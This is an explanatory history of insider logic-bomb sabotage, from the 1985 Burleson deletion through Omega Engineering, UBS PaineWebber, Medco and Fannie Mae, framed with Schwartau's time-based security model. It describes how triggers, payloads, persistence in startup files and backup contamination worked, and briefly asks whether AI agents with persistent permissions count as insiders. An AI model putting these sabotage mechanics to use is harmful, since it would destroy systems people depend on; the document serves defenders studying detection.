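# Human insiders who gained machine speed through logic bombs and scripts

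## What a logic bomb is, and how to measure the time left to stop one

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in a computer system to do damage when a set condition is met. The official US definition, in the *logic bomb* glossary entry of the national standards institute, NIST, covers only code inserted intentionally, which excludes an ordinary bug that happens to surface on a certain date. *When Deviant Behavior In The Workplace Gets Technical* (Torres-Baumgarten and McCrea, 2008) contrasts logic bombs, which employees generally write to attack only their employer's systems, with viruses, which often come from an unknown place and strike any system within reach. A logic bomb went off at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in March 2002. Another, at the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008, was discovered before its trigger date.

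### Insiders, privileged access and scripts

A company's servers are the computers that hold its files and run its shared programs. Most employees can use what is on them but change very little. A few people have privileged access, meaning administrator rights that let them alter or delete systems that others depend on. Someone needs these rights to install updates and retire old machines.

An administrator in charge of a thousand servers usually manages them with scripts, short programs that carry out a series of commands without a person typing each one. A script that erases every machine overnight can look much like one that installs an update on them, and an administrator can run both with the same access rights.

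An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or partner who has, or recently had, authorised access to an organisation's systems. The *Insider Threat Mitigation* page of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counts anyone who "has or had authorized access", as well as people who merely know the organisation's resources well. People now disagree about whether the term should include software. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026, and according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers only AI that people use to deceive staff. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, argued in the same article that AI agents inside a company should count as insiders too. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software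 tools. Companies already give such agents broad and often persistent permissions.

### Trigger and payload

A logic bomb has a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a payload, the part that does the damage. Robillard (2004), in *Diffusing a Logic Bomb*, lists the common triggers. The simplest is a date on the system clock. A countdown runs independently of that clock, so setting the clock back does not delay it. The insider can also use the scheduler, the standard program that starts routine jobs at fixed hours. With a reset, the insider keeps postponing the date by another six months while employed, and the bomb goes off when the date arrives after they have been dismissed and can no longer postpone it.

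The most important trigger for managers is a change of state. The code periodically checks whether a certain name is still in the personnel database, or whether a certain account is still active, and runs the payload if it is not. In that case, closing a suspect employee's account, the organisation's standard remedy, starts the damage.

The payload runs with the rights of whatever account launches it, so it can reach everything an administrator can if it runs from an administrator's account, but may be unable to delete anything important from a clerk's. Robillard points out that an insider can do the damage without a new program by having the approved scheduler pass a destructive instruction to the approved database tool, and that a defence which admits only approved software lets both programs run.

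### What organisations assume about a single person

Employers cannot inspect motives. When someone acts with legitimate credentials, Booth says, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Employers still grant privileged access, and they have several reasons to think this tolerable. Most people are honest, and the law deters some of the rest. Another reason, seldom stated, is that a single person works slowly enough that colleagues will notice the harm and stop it before it goes far.

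There is reason to doubt this even when the insider uses no code, because a slow act helps the defender only if the defender can see it. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020), the UN nuclear agency's guide for plant operators, says that insiders' access, authority and knowledge let them choose both the most vulnerable target and the best time to act. It also warns that an insider may spread an act over a long period to improve the odds of success, for instance by removing nuclear material in amounts too small for instruments to detect. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, says in its own guide that a thief can send a lifetime of design work abroad in a few minutes, while a disgruntled employee can leak data for years.

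The claim that people are slow is too broad to test. A testable version must specify particular periods and what anyone could have seen during each.

### Four phases and one window

A harmful act by an insider with code divides into four phases.

Preparation is the period in which the insider plans, writes, tests and installs the code. It happens at human speed, and the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* describes months or even years of planning.

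Dormancy runs from when the insider plants the logic bomb to when it triggers. During this phase, a search could find the code before it breaks anything. An attack has no dormant phase if the insider types the commands or starts the script on the spot.

Execution is the period from the first damage to the last. In automated execution, a script moves from one step to the next without a human decision, so nobody reconsiders partway through.

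Recovery is the period in which the organisation rebuilds, mostly from backups. Robillard warns that if the insider planted the logic bomb long ago, the backups may contain it too. A restored bomb with a date trigger can go off at once because the date has passed. One with a sixty-day countdown may restart its count, so it could go unnoticed for another two months.

The time window runs across all four. It opens with the first sign that someone could notice and closes once nobody can prevent or undo the harm, which may be before or after execution ends. If good backups are stored where the payload cannot reach them, the window stays open after the last server goes down, although it is then too late to prevent the outage. If the insider destroyed the backups first, the window may close within seconds of the first deletion.

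### Schwartau's condition

The standard way to compare these times comes from Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant. By his account in *Time Based Security*, the idea grew out of years of conversation with Bob Ayers, formerly of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, and a good many napkin drawings in Warsaw. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, date the concept to 1999, but it was public before that. Schwartau (1998), in *Introducing the Time Based Security model*, presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON on 1 August 1998, and the written statement, Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998), came out the same year in the journal *Computers & Security*. The condition is:

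P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long a safeguard holds off an attacker. Detection time (D) is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and reaction time (R) is how long the defender then takes to stop it or repair the damage. The system counts as secure if P is greater than D + R.

Schwartau explains the quantities with a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks the plate-glass window, so P is zero. The alarm detects the blow within about a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. By the formula, the shop has no security, only an exposure time E = D + R of 121 seconds, and the owner must ask how much a robber can carry off in that time. In his computer network example, detection takes ten seconds and reaction takes nine minutes: two to notify someone, five for that person to get to a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. Exposure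 is therefore nine minutes and ten seconds, though he admits that the five-minute estimate is optimistic for any company whose staff go out to lunch.

He leaves insiders out of that calculation, which fits them poorly. An administrator already has access, so if P is the time a barrier holds, it is zero from the first day of employment. Farhang and Grossklags define protection time as the time the attacker needs to carry out the attack. This definition suits insiders better, because doing damage takes time even with full access. Under it, assuming that people act slowly means assuming that the employer gets a large P at no cost.

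Engineers who protect buildings use the same comparison and have sharpened it. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, stress that delay before detection is of no value, since guards who know nothing do not set out. What counts is the delay still ahead of the intruder at the moment of the alarm. Rearranging Schwartau's formula gives the same thing:

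P − D > R

The manual defines the critical detection point as the last moment when the remaining delay is still longer than the response time. An alarm after that point comes too late to prevent the loss.

Real numbers for the rule are hard to find. Attrition.org's review of the book *Time Based Security* found that it gave a clear overview but no grounded method for applying its ideas to a working network. Farhang and Grossklags looked for actual values in a public collection of breach reports. Of the 1,795 reports of hacking or malicious software, 150 included an exact discovery time and only five included an exact time for the removal of data. Only four included both, a very small sample, and in all four the data was removed before anyone noticed.

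### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented, to show how the quantities interact.

Suppose an insider with privileged access sets out to delete 1,000 servers by hand, at two minutes each. The job would take a little over 33 hours without a break. If detection and response together take one hour, the insider deletes about 30 servers before being stopped, leaving about 970 intact.

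The condition holds easily for the company as a whole, since 2,000 minutes is far more than 60, but it fails for any one of the first 30 servers, which takes only two minutes. Human slowness therefore limits the loss without preventing it, and an insider who knows which 30 machines matter most can do a great deal of damage in an hour.

Now suppose the same insider runs a script that works on all 1,000 servers at once and finishes in ten minutes. P drops from 2,000 minutes to ten, while D + R is still 60. The response is complete fifty minutes after all 1,000 servers have been erased, and halving the response time would still save none of them. Even a response at minute five might not save half the servers, because the script erases them in parallel and could leave all 1,000 half-erased.

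Defenders can automate too. Schwartau's *Analogue Network Security* (2015) charts manual detection and reaction in seconds, and automatic detection and reaction in milliseconds. A safeguard that automatically blocked mass deletion could in principle stop a ten-minute script before it finished. But an insider may control the safeguard. Robillard notes that layered defences may fail to stop a disgruntled employee who built them.

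If the insider plants the same script three weeks before its trigger date, the window grows from ten minutes to about 500 hours, even though the script executes as fast as before. Assume that half of the hour's delay was response, so that removing the code takes thirty minutes once someone has found it. The critical detection point is then thirty minutes before the trigger, and anyone who finds the code before that point can prevent all of the damage. During those weeks, someone could notice a scheduled job that nobody had ordered or a system file that no longer matched its clean copy. Robillard recommends routine checks for both, and cites a 1987 case from London, Ontario, in which an employee had set a logic bomb to knock out the company's entire system on a certain date. The company found it in time, and a police sergeant said that the system would otherwise have been down for months.

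A window of 500 hours gives defenders only a chance to stop the bomb, though, and D varies from phase to phase. People notice missing servers within minutes, but a dormant script breaks nothing, so nobody reports it. In the 150 incidents that Farhang and Grossklags could time, discovery took 198 days on average; defenders had found about 23 per cent within 20 days and about a third within 60. If defenders found dormant logic bombs at that rate, three weeks would be enough roughly one time in four. The comparison is loose because Farhang and Grossklags left out incidents classed purely as insider misuse. An employer who requires a second person to approve every change to an important system (change control) ought to do much better.

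Dormancy is also a trade-off for the insider. An insider who wants to be out of the building or off the payroll when the damage starts has to leave the code in place until then, where defenders may find it. Starting the script in person avoids that wait, and defenders can then stop it only by noticing visible signs of the preparation or by acting within the ten minutes it runs.

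## 1985 to 2002: logic bombs that went off, from Omega Engineering to UBS PaineWebber

On Saturday 21 September 1985, an accountant in Fort Worth, Texas, went to prepare the monthly commission payments for about 450 sales agents and could not find the records. His company, USPA, sold insurance and securities, mostly at US military bases, and paid about two million dollars in commissions each month. His two backup copies were also gone. Someone had deleted 168,000 records, according to Texas Monthly.

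Two days earlier USPA had fired Donald Burleson, a senior programmer who was also the security officer for its computer system. A jury convicted him of harmful access to a computer, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. In *Burleson v. State*, Justice Hill (1991) set out the sequence from the computer's activity logs. On 2 September, a public holiday, someone signed on at Burleson's terminal with both of his passwords and worked on two programs, one to delete records and the other to copy programs, rename them and move them around the system. On 3 September someone used the same terminal to call up both programs again. At about 3:00 a.m. on 21 September, an intruder switched on several terminals in the office, and at 3:37 entered the instructions that started the deletion. Staff discovered the loss nearly five hours later, at about 8:30. The building had been empty for most of that time,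 because the last employee had gone home at 1:00 and did not return until 7:30.

This was only partly a logic bomb, since a person came in to start the first deletion. But the code also checked the date whenever certain everyday programs ran, according to Texas Monthly, and its author had set it to strike again at each monthly payroll.

The preparation left traces that anyone with the right access could have found. Burleson's colleague Duane Benson, who led the investigation, had a junior programmer list every program created in the past month. The staff could account for all but 18 of the 250 programs, and those 18 all dated from the holiday weekend. Nobody had run such a search in the two and a half weeks before the deletion, and Burleson, the security officer, was the person whose job came closest to it. His managers had other hints. Just before firing him, they found that his personal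 library of files had disappeared, and his habit of keeping duplicate office keys was a standing joke. Burleson denied everything, and his lawyers pointed out that Benson, the main witness against him, had the same skills and opportunity. The court gave Burleson seven years' probation and ordered him to pay $11,800.

### Omega Engineering, 1996

Timothy Lloyd set up the computer network at Omega Engineering's plant in Bridgeport, New Jersey, and was the network's only administrator. The plant made measuring instruments for customers such as NASA and the US Navy. Omega fired Lloyd on 10 July 1996 and escorted him out. His logic bomb went off on the morning of 31 July, when a worker logged on to the central server. The worker saw a message about a repair to the operating system, and then the server crashed. Judge Sloviter (2001), in *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd*, put the loss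 at about 1,200 programs, including the instructions that ran the plant's machines.

The cause was not established until February 1997. Computerworld's *The Omega Files* (2000) describes how Greg Olson, of the data-recovery firm Ontrack, pieced together six lines of code that would run when anyone logged on after 30 July 1996. He made an exact copy of the server, set its clock to 1 January, 30 April and 30 July in turn, and logged on each time. Nothing happened on those dates, but when he set the clock to 31 July and logged on, the code deleted everything on the copy.

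The message about a repair came from a standard deletion tool that someone had altered to report that it was "fixing" files while it erased them. This gave anyone watching a reason to wait instead of cutting the power. The code then purged the server's record of where the deleted files had been. The data was still on the disk, but in fragments that nobody could put back together.

Olson also found three earlier versions, dated 21 February, 21 April and 30 May. One aimed the deletion at a small test folder, and the last was identical to the final code. Lloyd's time cards showed he had stayed late on those dates or a few days before. The U.S. Department of Justice said the tests worked and that Lloyd restored the data afterwards, so the company noticed nothing.

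Lloyd had also left Omega without backup copies. In late June, according to government witnesses, he introduced a "clean up" policy that required staff to save their files on the central server and keep no copies of their own. A colleague, Courtney Walsh, objected that this could bring down the whole system. On 1 July Lloyd took the backup tape from a filing cabinet in the personnel department and never returned it. In August the Secret Service, which investigates computer crime, found two Omega backup tapes at his house in Delaware, both blank. Computerworld reported that someone had wiped them the day before the plant manager, Jim Ferguson, came to the house to plead for them. If that is right, a copy of the programs may have survived for days after the crash, and a fast enough search warrant might have saved it.

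Defence witnesses disputed some of this. Two former employees said they had kept copies on floppy disks and that their machines still worked. But the loss was permanent for Omega as a whole. The company estimated it at more than $10 million, and 80 people eventually lost their jobs.

By late June Ferguson had decided to fire Lloyd, and he worried that afterwards nobody else would be able to get into the network. He asked Lloyd to give three other people access, but Lloyd never did. Omega fired him anyway. For the next 21 days the company had no administrator and no backup tape, and apparently nobody looked in the filing cabinet. A new backup made in those three weeks would have preserved the programs, but also the logic bomb.

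Lloyd said he was innocent, and his lawyers argued that he could not have sabotaged a server he no longer had access to after his dismissal. That is a weak defence against a charge of planting a logic bomb, because the insider needs access only until the code is in place. Their better argument was that someone else could have done it. One prosecution witness conceded that at least seven employees had full administrator rights, and a man who had helped install the network said that everyone who logged on had them.

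The jury convicted Lloyd of computer sabotage and acquitted him of transporting stolen equipment. Three days later a juror called the court to say she was uncomfortable with her vote. At a hearing the following week, she said that during deliberations she had seen a television report about the "Love Bug", an email virus, and had thought Lloyd might have set off the code remotely. The trial judge ordered a new trial because the prosecution had never argued that. The appeal court reversed that order in October 2001 and restored the verdict, according to Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur*. Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and ordered to repay more than $2 million, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*.

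### Roger Duronio's bonus and his bet against UBS

*Software "time bomber" goes to prison* (Bowman, 2002) reported Lloyd's sentence on 27 February 2002. Five days later, a much larger logic bomb went off at UBS PaineWebber, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS. V. Grady O'Malley, who had prosecuted Lloyd, also prosecuted Roger Duronio for the attack, in the same federal court in Newark. UBS asked the judge to keep the trial secret to avoid embarrassment. The Register (2006) reported that the judge refused, so the managers who had dealt with the attack described it in open court.

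Duronio was a systems administrator in Weehawken, New Jersey, who earned a salary of $125,000 and could receive a bonus of up to $50,000. In 2000 he told his manager, Rajeev Khanna, that he was short of cash, and Khanna got him a $10,000 raise. In the autumn of 2001 it became clear that bonuses would shrink. Gaudin (2006) reported in *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial* that Duronio knew early because he managed a few people and took part in some of the discussions. Prosecutors said that he began building the logic bomb that November.

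UBS paid the bonuses on 22 February 2002, and Duronio got $32,500. Red in the face, he went to Khanna and demanded a written contract for the full $175,000 by the end of the day. Khanna tried to get one and failed. When he came back, Duronio had already packed his things in a box, and Khanna escorted him out.

Duronio went straight to his broker's office, where, the broker testified, he said something like "God knows what I can do to get even", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006). He was buying put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date and so gain value when the share price falls. In the indictment, prosecutors listed 318 such contracts on UBS shares, which cost $21,762 and were all due to expire on 15 March, according to the department's *Disgruntled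 UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002).

The dates of the purchases were damaging evidence. The prosecution said in its closing argument that Duronio had never bought a put before February 2002 and never bought one afterwards (Gaudin 2006, *Prosecutors*). He bought 20 puts six business days before the attack, 120 two days before it and 187 on the last business day before it. He had cashed in a retirement account to pay for them.

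The bet also helps explain the design of the attack. His options expired 11 days after the trigger date, so slow or hidden damage was useless to him. He needed a failure big enough for investors to notice at once, and he set it for 9:30 on a Monday morning, when the stock market opened. But UBS shares held steady, and he lost the $23,000 he had put in.

### The four parts of the UBS logic bomb

Keith Jones, the prosecution's forensic expert, divided the code into a trigger, a payload, a delivery mechanism and a persistence mechanism. The slides in *Smoke 'em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007) show how each one worked.

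The trigger was a small program that ran continuously on every infected machine. It checked whether the month was March, April or May, then whether the day was Monday, then whether it was past 9:00, then whether it was past 9:30. If any check failed, it paused before trying again: for ten days if the month was wrong, a day if only the day was wrong, and an hour or a minute as the time came close. Because it was paused nearly all the time, it used almost no computing power and would not have slowed the machines enough for anyone to notice.

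The payload was a renamed copy of the ordinary Unix command for deleting files. Once the trigger's conditions were met, it began deleting every file on the machine.

A script delivered the logic bomb to a list of machines. On each one, it copied the trigger into place, created the renamed delete command, altered a startup file and set the trigger running. An administrator working by hand would have had to repeat these steps more than a thousand times. Automation therefore saved the insider labour weeks before it did any damage.

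A few lines hidden in each machine's startup file relaunched the trigger after every restart. Restarting a faulty machine is one of the first things a technician tries, and here it reactivated the logic bomb.

The delivery script installed the trigger twice on each machine and scheduled the second copy to start at 9:30 on Friday 1 March. Prosecutors said the duplicate was insurance in case someone found and deleted the first. It would also have helped if the first copy had begun a ten-day pause in the last days of February, which could have made it miss the morning of 4 March. The second copy would check once a day from Friday, so it would check at 9:30 on Monday 4 March.

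The logic bomb was between 50 and 70 lines long. Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, called it "unsophisticated and sophomoric" and suggested that someone else had planted it as a prank. Mike Worman, an examiner who had reviewed the source code, disagreed in an article for the SANS Institute. He thought the code was simple, elegant and plainly built to destroy file systems when trading opened. Both descriptions can be true, since none of its four parts was technically hard for an administrator who could already change every server.

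### Monday 4 March 2002

Elvira Maria Rodriguez, the manager responsible for keeping the branch servers running, was on her weekly conference call when the market opened. Her computer beeped and showed "cannot find", then the screen froze. She saw on her phone that 60 calls had come in at once, instead of the usual two or three. *Nightmare On Wall Street*, a report of her testimony, gives this account of the first minute.

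It therefore took almost no time for someone to notice that something was wrong, but longer to work out what it was. The prosecutor Mauro Wolfe said in *PaineWebber Systems Admin Faces Trial For Computer Sabotage* (Gaudin, 2006) that by about ten o'clock staff had realised this was a single failure across the whole network. Wolfe added that UBS had designed the network so that everything would not crash at once. Such designs protect against faults that strike machines separately, such as a broken disk or a power cut in one town, but do little against an administrator who has put the same code on all the machines. Prosecutors said that Duronio had put his code on the backup servers too.

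Technicians also tried restoring servers from backup, but the servers went down again within minutes. A backup made after the bomb was planted would contain it too, a danger that Robillard warns of. The trigger's last condition was that the time be 9:30 or later on a Monday, which stayed true until midnight, so the restored servers probably met all the conditions and began deleting again.

While trying to bring back a main server, Rodriguez noticed an unfamiliar command that hung the system every time it ran. It was the renamed delete command. Her team renamed it again so that the system could not find it, then restarted the server. Disabling this payload was enough to save the files, even with the other three parts of the logic bomb still in place. Rodriguez tested the fix and began sending it out to the branches.

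The remaining repairs were slow. One type of server took 30 to 60 minutes to restore. Another, which made up two-thirds of the total, took close to two hours, or as many as four to six if there were complications. Restoring 2,000 servers would therefore take at least 3,000 hours, or about 15 hours for each of the 200 IBM technicians UBS sent to the branches, before counting travel and complications. One person had damaged every machine in parallel, but the technicians had to repair them more or less one at a time, in nearly 400 offices.

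More and more people joined the response as it fell behind. Six or seven people normally worked in the Weehawken control room. By mid-morning, 20 or 30 were in it, shouting questions and suggestions. About 50 people were working on the problem by noon, and hundreds across the country were working on it an hour later. Khanna, who ran the recovery, did not go home for three days. He and his team pulled 400 to 500 employees off their normal jobs, according to InformationWeek's *UBS Trial Puts Insider Security Threats At Center Stage*.

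Many servers were down for that day and part of the next, and some in remote offices were down for weeks. Wolfe said brokers could still trade, but not in their usual way. Worman wrote that the firm worked with pen and paper for more than a day. About a fifth of the servers had no backup tape, and UBS never fully restored some of them. Rodriguez estimated that fixing everything would have taken her a year of doing nothing else. For the next two or three years she took critical servers offline before each 4 March, in case a copy of the code was still on the network.

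### The number of machines, the cost and the verdict

Accounts of the attack give different totals. Prosecutors alleged in 2002 that Duronio had planted the code on some 1,000 of about 1,500 networked computers in the branches, and Jones concluded that it had begun deleting files on "over 1,000". Witnesses and reporters at the trial spoke of about 2,000 servers. The two figures probably count different things. Jones counted the machines on which he was satisfied the bomb had been installed, whereas Rodriguez described the servers her staff had to restore. *Smoke 'Em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007), the conference handout that went with Jones's slides, describes a network of more than 2,000 important servers, of which the bomb disabled "a large number". No source fully explains the gap, but it is safe to say that the code ran on more than 1,000 computers and that the outage affected up to about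 2,000 servers. Worman's "several thousand" copies may reflect the double installation.

The figures for people affected are easier to reconcile. *Nightmare On Wall Street* reports that 17,000 brokers could not trade. Gaudin reports Khanna's testimony that about 8,000 brokers could not trade and 9,000 other employees could not use their desktops, which also adds up to 17,000.

The clean-up cost $3,146,289. *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant* (Gaudin, 2006) reports a UBS witness's breakdown: $1,987,036 for technical consultants, $898,780 for hardware and $260,473 for investigators. Duronio argued on appeal that the hardware should not count in full because UBS kept using the new machines, but he lost. UBS never disclosed how much the interruption cost it in lost business, so the $3.1 million covers only repairs and is a poor measure of the total harm.

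The sources also differ on which crimes Duronio was convicted of. Judge McKee's appeal opinion, *USA v. Duronio* (2009), opens by describing a conviction for "mail fraud and computer fraud". Jones's slides list guilty verdicts for securities fraud and computer fraud, and acquittals on two counts of mail fraud. The Justice Department's statement on the day of the sentence matches the slides, as does the Associated Press' *Former Sys Admin Gets 8 Years for Computer Sabotage* (2006). The appeal opinion is almost certainly wrong on this point, but this did not affect its reasoning. Duronio was sentenced to 97 months, the top of the recommended range, and the appeal court upheld both the conviction and the sentence.

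### Did the deletion take seconds?

Jones concluded that the logic bomb executed at 9:30 and began deleting every file. People who retell the case tend to be less careful and say that the bomb destroyed the network in seconds. Worman wrote of enormous losses "in the blink of an eye", and Wolfe said that computers across the country "pretty much all went down at once".

In the last half hour the trigger checked the clock once a minute, so two machines could start deleting up to a minute apart. How long each machine then took to finish is unknown. Deleting everything on a large server takes time, but the server can stop working as soon as it loses a few essential files, which would explain why Rodriguez's screen froze at the start. The outage may have been almost immediate while the deletion went on for minutes or longer.

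Nobody is likely to settle this now. Jones joined the case more than a year after the attack and worked largely from backup tapes. *Defense Witness In UBS Trial Says Not Enough Evidence To Make Case*, in Bank Systems & Technology, reports that Kevin Faulkner, the defence's expert, complained that investigators had no exact images of the damaged disks. Jones replied that images would have been of little use because the files were gone.

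Whether the deletion took twenty seconds or twenty minutes hardly mattered to the defenders. In Schwartau's terms, they could stop it only if its running time, P, exceeded the time needed for detection plus reaction. Staff needed about half an hour to see that they had one problem and not hundreds, and longer to find the command responsible. To save the remaining files at 9:31, someone would have had to know what was happening and cut the power in some 370 branches.

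### The weeks before the trigger

Both Lloyd and Duronio left defenders far more time before the damage than during it.

| Phase | Omega Engineering | UBS PaineWebber |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Tests on 21 February, 21 April and 30 May 1996; backup tape removed on 1 July | November and December 2001, perhaps into February 2002 |
| Dormancy | About two months from the last test, including 21 days after Lloyd's dismissal | At least ten days, from the resignation on 22 February 2002, and probably more than two months |
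| Execution | Began at the first log-on of 31 July 1996; duration unknown | Began at 9:30 a.m. on 4 March 2002; duration unknown |
| Recovery | Months of attempts; programs never recovered | A day or more for many servers, weeks for some, never complete |

Prosecutors gave different dates for Duronio's work on the UBS code. In the indictment, they said he worked on it until February, but at the trial they said he did the work in November and December. Worman places the distribution of the code just before New Year, while most of the technical staff were on holiday.

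During that time every infected machine carried an altered startup file, an unapproved program and a second copy of the delete command under a strange name. Comparing an infected machine with a clean one would have exposed all three. The trial reports do not mention anyone making such a comparison.

UBS also had logs of Duronio's connections from home and of when he switched to root, the Unix account with full control of the system. Jones later matched these to the times when the code was created or changed. Before 4 March, though, the logs showed little more than an administrator logging in to servers he was paid to administer, because some 40 administrators shared one root password and the system could not tell which of them had given a command. According to Adams, UBS's own auditors had pointed this out in January 2002, when the bomb was probably already in place, but they were not looking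 for it.

Duronio's anger was no secret either. Khanna knew about the money trouble and the ultimatum, but he had also rated Duronio's work as satisfactory, and anger over bonuses is common at brokerages. UBS followed normal practice and walked him out of the building, but his code could run without him. His brokers knew the most suspicious fact, which was that a man of 60 with modest means was staking his retirement savings on a sudden fall in his former employer's shares. They thought it was a foolish investment and had no reason to think about servers, while UBS had no way of knowing about the trades. The Secret Service connected these facts only after the attack. When agents searched Duronio's home on 21 March, they found the trigger's source code on two of his computers and a printout of it on the bedroom dresser.

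Sources disagree about whether UBS should have caught him. Adams told the jury that the network was full of holes. Jones, who had spent three years studying it, called its security "strong" in Network Computing's *Verdict's In* and said that the company knew its weaknesses and was working on them. In *Spotlight On*, Collins, Cappelli and colleagues (2013) maintain that every attack they describe could have been prevented or caught earlier. Two of their anonymous cases closely match Omega and UBS. Worman doubted that change control alone could stop an administrator with access to everything, and Eric Maiwald, an analyst Gaudin interviewed before the trial, warned that too many controls would keep administrators from doing their jobs.

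The strongest argument for prevention is that Duronio had to leave the same changes on more than 1,000 machines to hit the whole network at once, and a defender needed to find them on only one. But the check had to be out of his reach because, as Faulkner pointed out, a root user can edit many of the logs that are supposed to record what root users do. Jones and Belani recommended sending logs of administrators' actions to a central store that nobody can alter, and having someone other than the administrators read them where possible.

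## 1991 to 2009: logic bombs found in time at General Dynamics, Medco and Fannie Mae

Colleagues of the insiders at General Dynamics, Medco and Fannie Mae found the logic bombs in time, whereas nobody at Omega or UBS found the code in the weeks before it ran.

The earliest of the three cases was at the defence contractor General Dynamics. Michael Lauffenburger, a 31-year-old programmer, had joined its Space Systems Division in San Diego in June 1989. He was the main designer of a central record-keeping program for the Atlas rocket, so he had unlimited access to its files. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Firm Uncovers Computer 'Logic Bomb'* (1991), he apparently felt the company did not appreciate his work. In March 1991 he wrote a program named "Cleanup", and four days later he resigned. He set it to run at 6 p.m. on Friday 24 May, the start of a holiday weekend. It was to destroy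 a database of Atlas parts, delete a set of programs the company used to answer government requests, and then delete itself.

Investigators believed he wanted General Dynamics to hire him back as a consultant, at a higher rate, to repair the damage. For that to work, the company had to notice the loss without discovering its cause. With most staff away until Tuesday, the program would have had more than three days to finish and disappear.

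But the program would delete itself only at the end, so until 24 May it sat on the company's mainframe, where other programmers could find it. One of them found it by accident and disarmed it. The Los Angeles Times put the discovery in April, while an Associated Press report, Stars and Stripes' *Man sentenced for setting up computer virus* (1992), put it in early May. Lauffenburger had planned for the program to lie dormant for 54 to 84 days, depending on which day in March he finished it. A discovery in April would have come at least 24 days before the program was due to run, and one in early May two or three weeks before.

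Officials said in 1991 that the bomb would have impaired the company's reports to the government but not the building or launching of rockets, and they put the cost of repairs at more than $100,000. Some coverage implied higher stakes, with the Associated Press writing that the bomb could have erased national security data. Lauffenburger pleaded guilty to attempted computer tampering in November 1991, as the newspaper's *Other News* (1991) reported. He was fined $5,000 and given three years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

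William Braniff, the federal prosecutor in San Diego, said that computers could "extend an individual's power not only over space but over time". Lauffenburger could do damage in May without being there, but he had to leave his program in place from March, which gave the company time to find it.

### Medco, 2003 to 2005

Yung-Hsun Lin was a systems administrator at Medco Health Solutions, a New Jersey company that handled prescriptions. In 2003 the drug maker Merck was spinning off Medco, and that September Lin and his colleagues emailed each other about coming layoffs among the administrators. At the start of October he added destructive code to existing scripts on Medco's servers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer "Logic Bomb"* (2006) dates this to 3 October, while the same office's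 *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting "Logic Bomb"* (2008) gives 2 October. Lin set the code to run on 23 April 2004, his birthday.

Lin kept his job in the layoffs of 6 October, but he left the bomb in place. It stayed live because he had tied it to a date rather than to his own dismissal. In November he adjusted the code.

The payload would have wiped more than 70 servers. One database on them listed conflicts between each patient's prescribed drugs, and pharmacists routinely checked it before dispensing a medicine. Good backups could have restored the database, but they could not have undone the harm to a patient who took conflicting drugs during the outage.

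The logic bomb did not go off on 23 April 2004, Lin's birthday, because he had made a programming error. By then it had been on the servers undetected for 204 days, counting from 2 October. If Lin had written the code correctly, Medco would have suffered much as Omega and UBS did. Lloyd had tested his code three times at Omega before using it, but Lin may not have fully tested his before the day it was due to run.

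Prosecutors said that Lin corrected the error between 20 and 22 September 2004 and reset the trigger for his next birthday, 23 April 2005. On 1 January 2005, another administrator investigating a system error found the code disguised among the other scripts. This was day 457, 112 days before the code was due to run. Medco's security staff then disabled it. Prosecutors did not say whether Lin's code had caused the system error.

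Lin's mistake had extended the bomb's planned dormancy from 204 days to 569. Because of it, he also returned to edit the code, so he made unapproved changes to Medco's servers at least three times in a year, and apparently nobody questioned any of them. He pleaded guilty to one count and received 30 months in prison, which prosecutors believed was the longest federal sentence for attempting to damage a computer system. He also had to pay Medco $81,200.

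### Fannie Mae: the afternoon of 24 October 2008

Fannie Mae buys home loans from American lenders. Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor employed by OmniTech, had worked for about three years as a Unix engineer at its data centre in Urbana, Maryland. He wrote scripts for Fannie Mae's servers and had root access to them. *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement FBI agent Jessica Nye used to ask a judge for an arrest warrant in January 2009, gives the fullest account of the case.

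On 10 or 11 October Makwana wrote a script that changed settings on the servers without his supervisor's permission. Nye treats this as an error, not malice. Makwana's managers then let him keep writing scripts but no longer allowed him to send them out to the servers. He still had root access, so the restriction depended on his obeying it.

A manager dismissed him over the same error on Friday 24 October, between 1:00 and 1:30 p.m. He did not seem surprised. At about 2:00 he emailed OmniTech about the dismissal, and in the next half hour he learned that he had to hand in his badge and laptop by the end of the day. At 2:53 someone using his account logged in from his laptop to a development server, a machine on which engineers write new scripts, and gained root access. Between 3:01 and 3:32 someone browsed the web from the laptop under his username and password. The laptop's last recorded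 activity was at about 4:30, and he returned it at about 4:45. Fannie Mae's procurement department, which controlled contractors' accounts, did not close his until late that evening.

On this record, Makwana set up an attack on the whole network in about 97 minutes. He may have worked on it earlier. In an email from his last day or the few days before it, he told relatives in India not to return to the United States. But a copy of the development server from 21 October contained none of the files, so if he had already written them, he was keeping them somewhere else.

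The company could have prevented this by closing one account in the hour and a half between the dismissal and the login. Closing it that evening was too late, because the code could already run without him. Many companies were slower. BetaNews' *Fannie Mae dodges a contractor's logic bomb* cites a May 2008 survey by the software company Symark, in which more than 30 per cent of companies took at least three days to close the accounts of people they had dismissed, and 12 per cent took more than a month.

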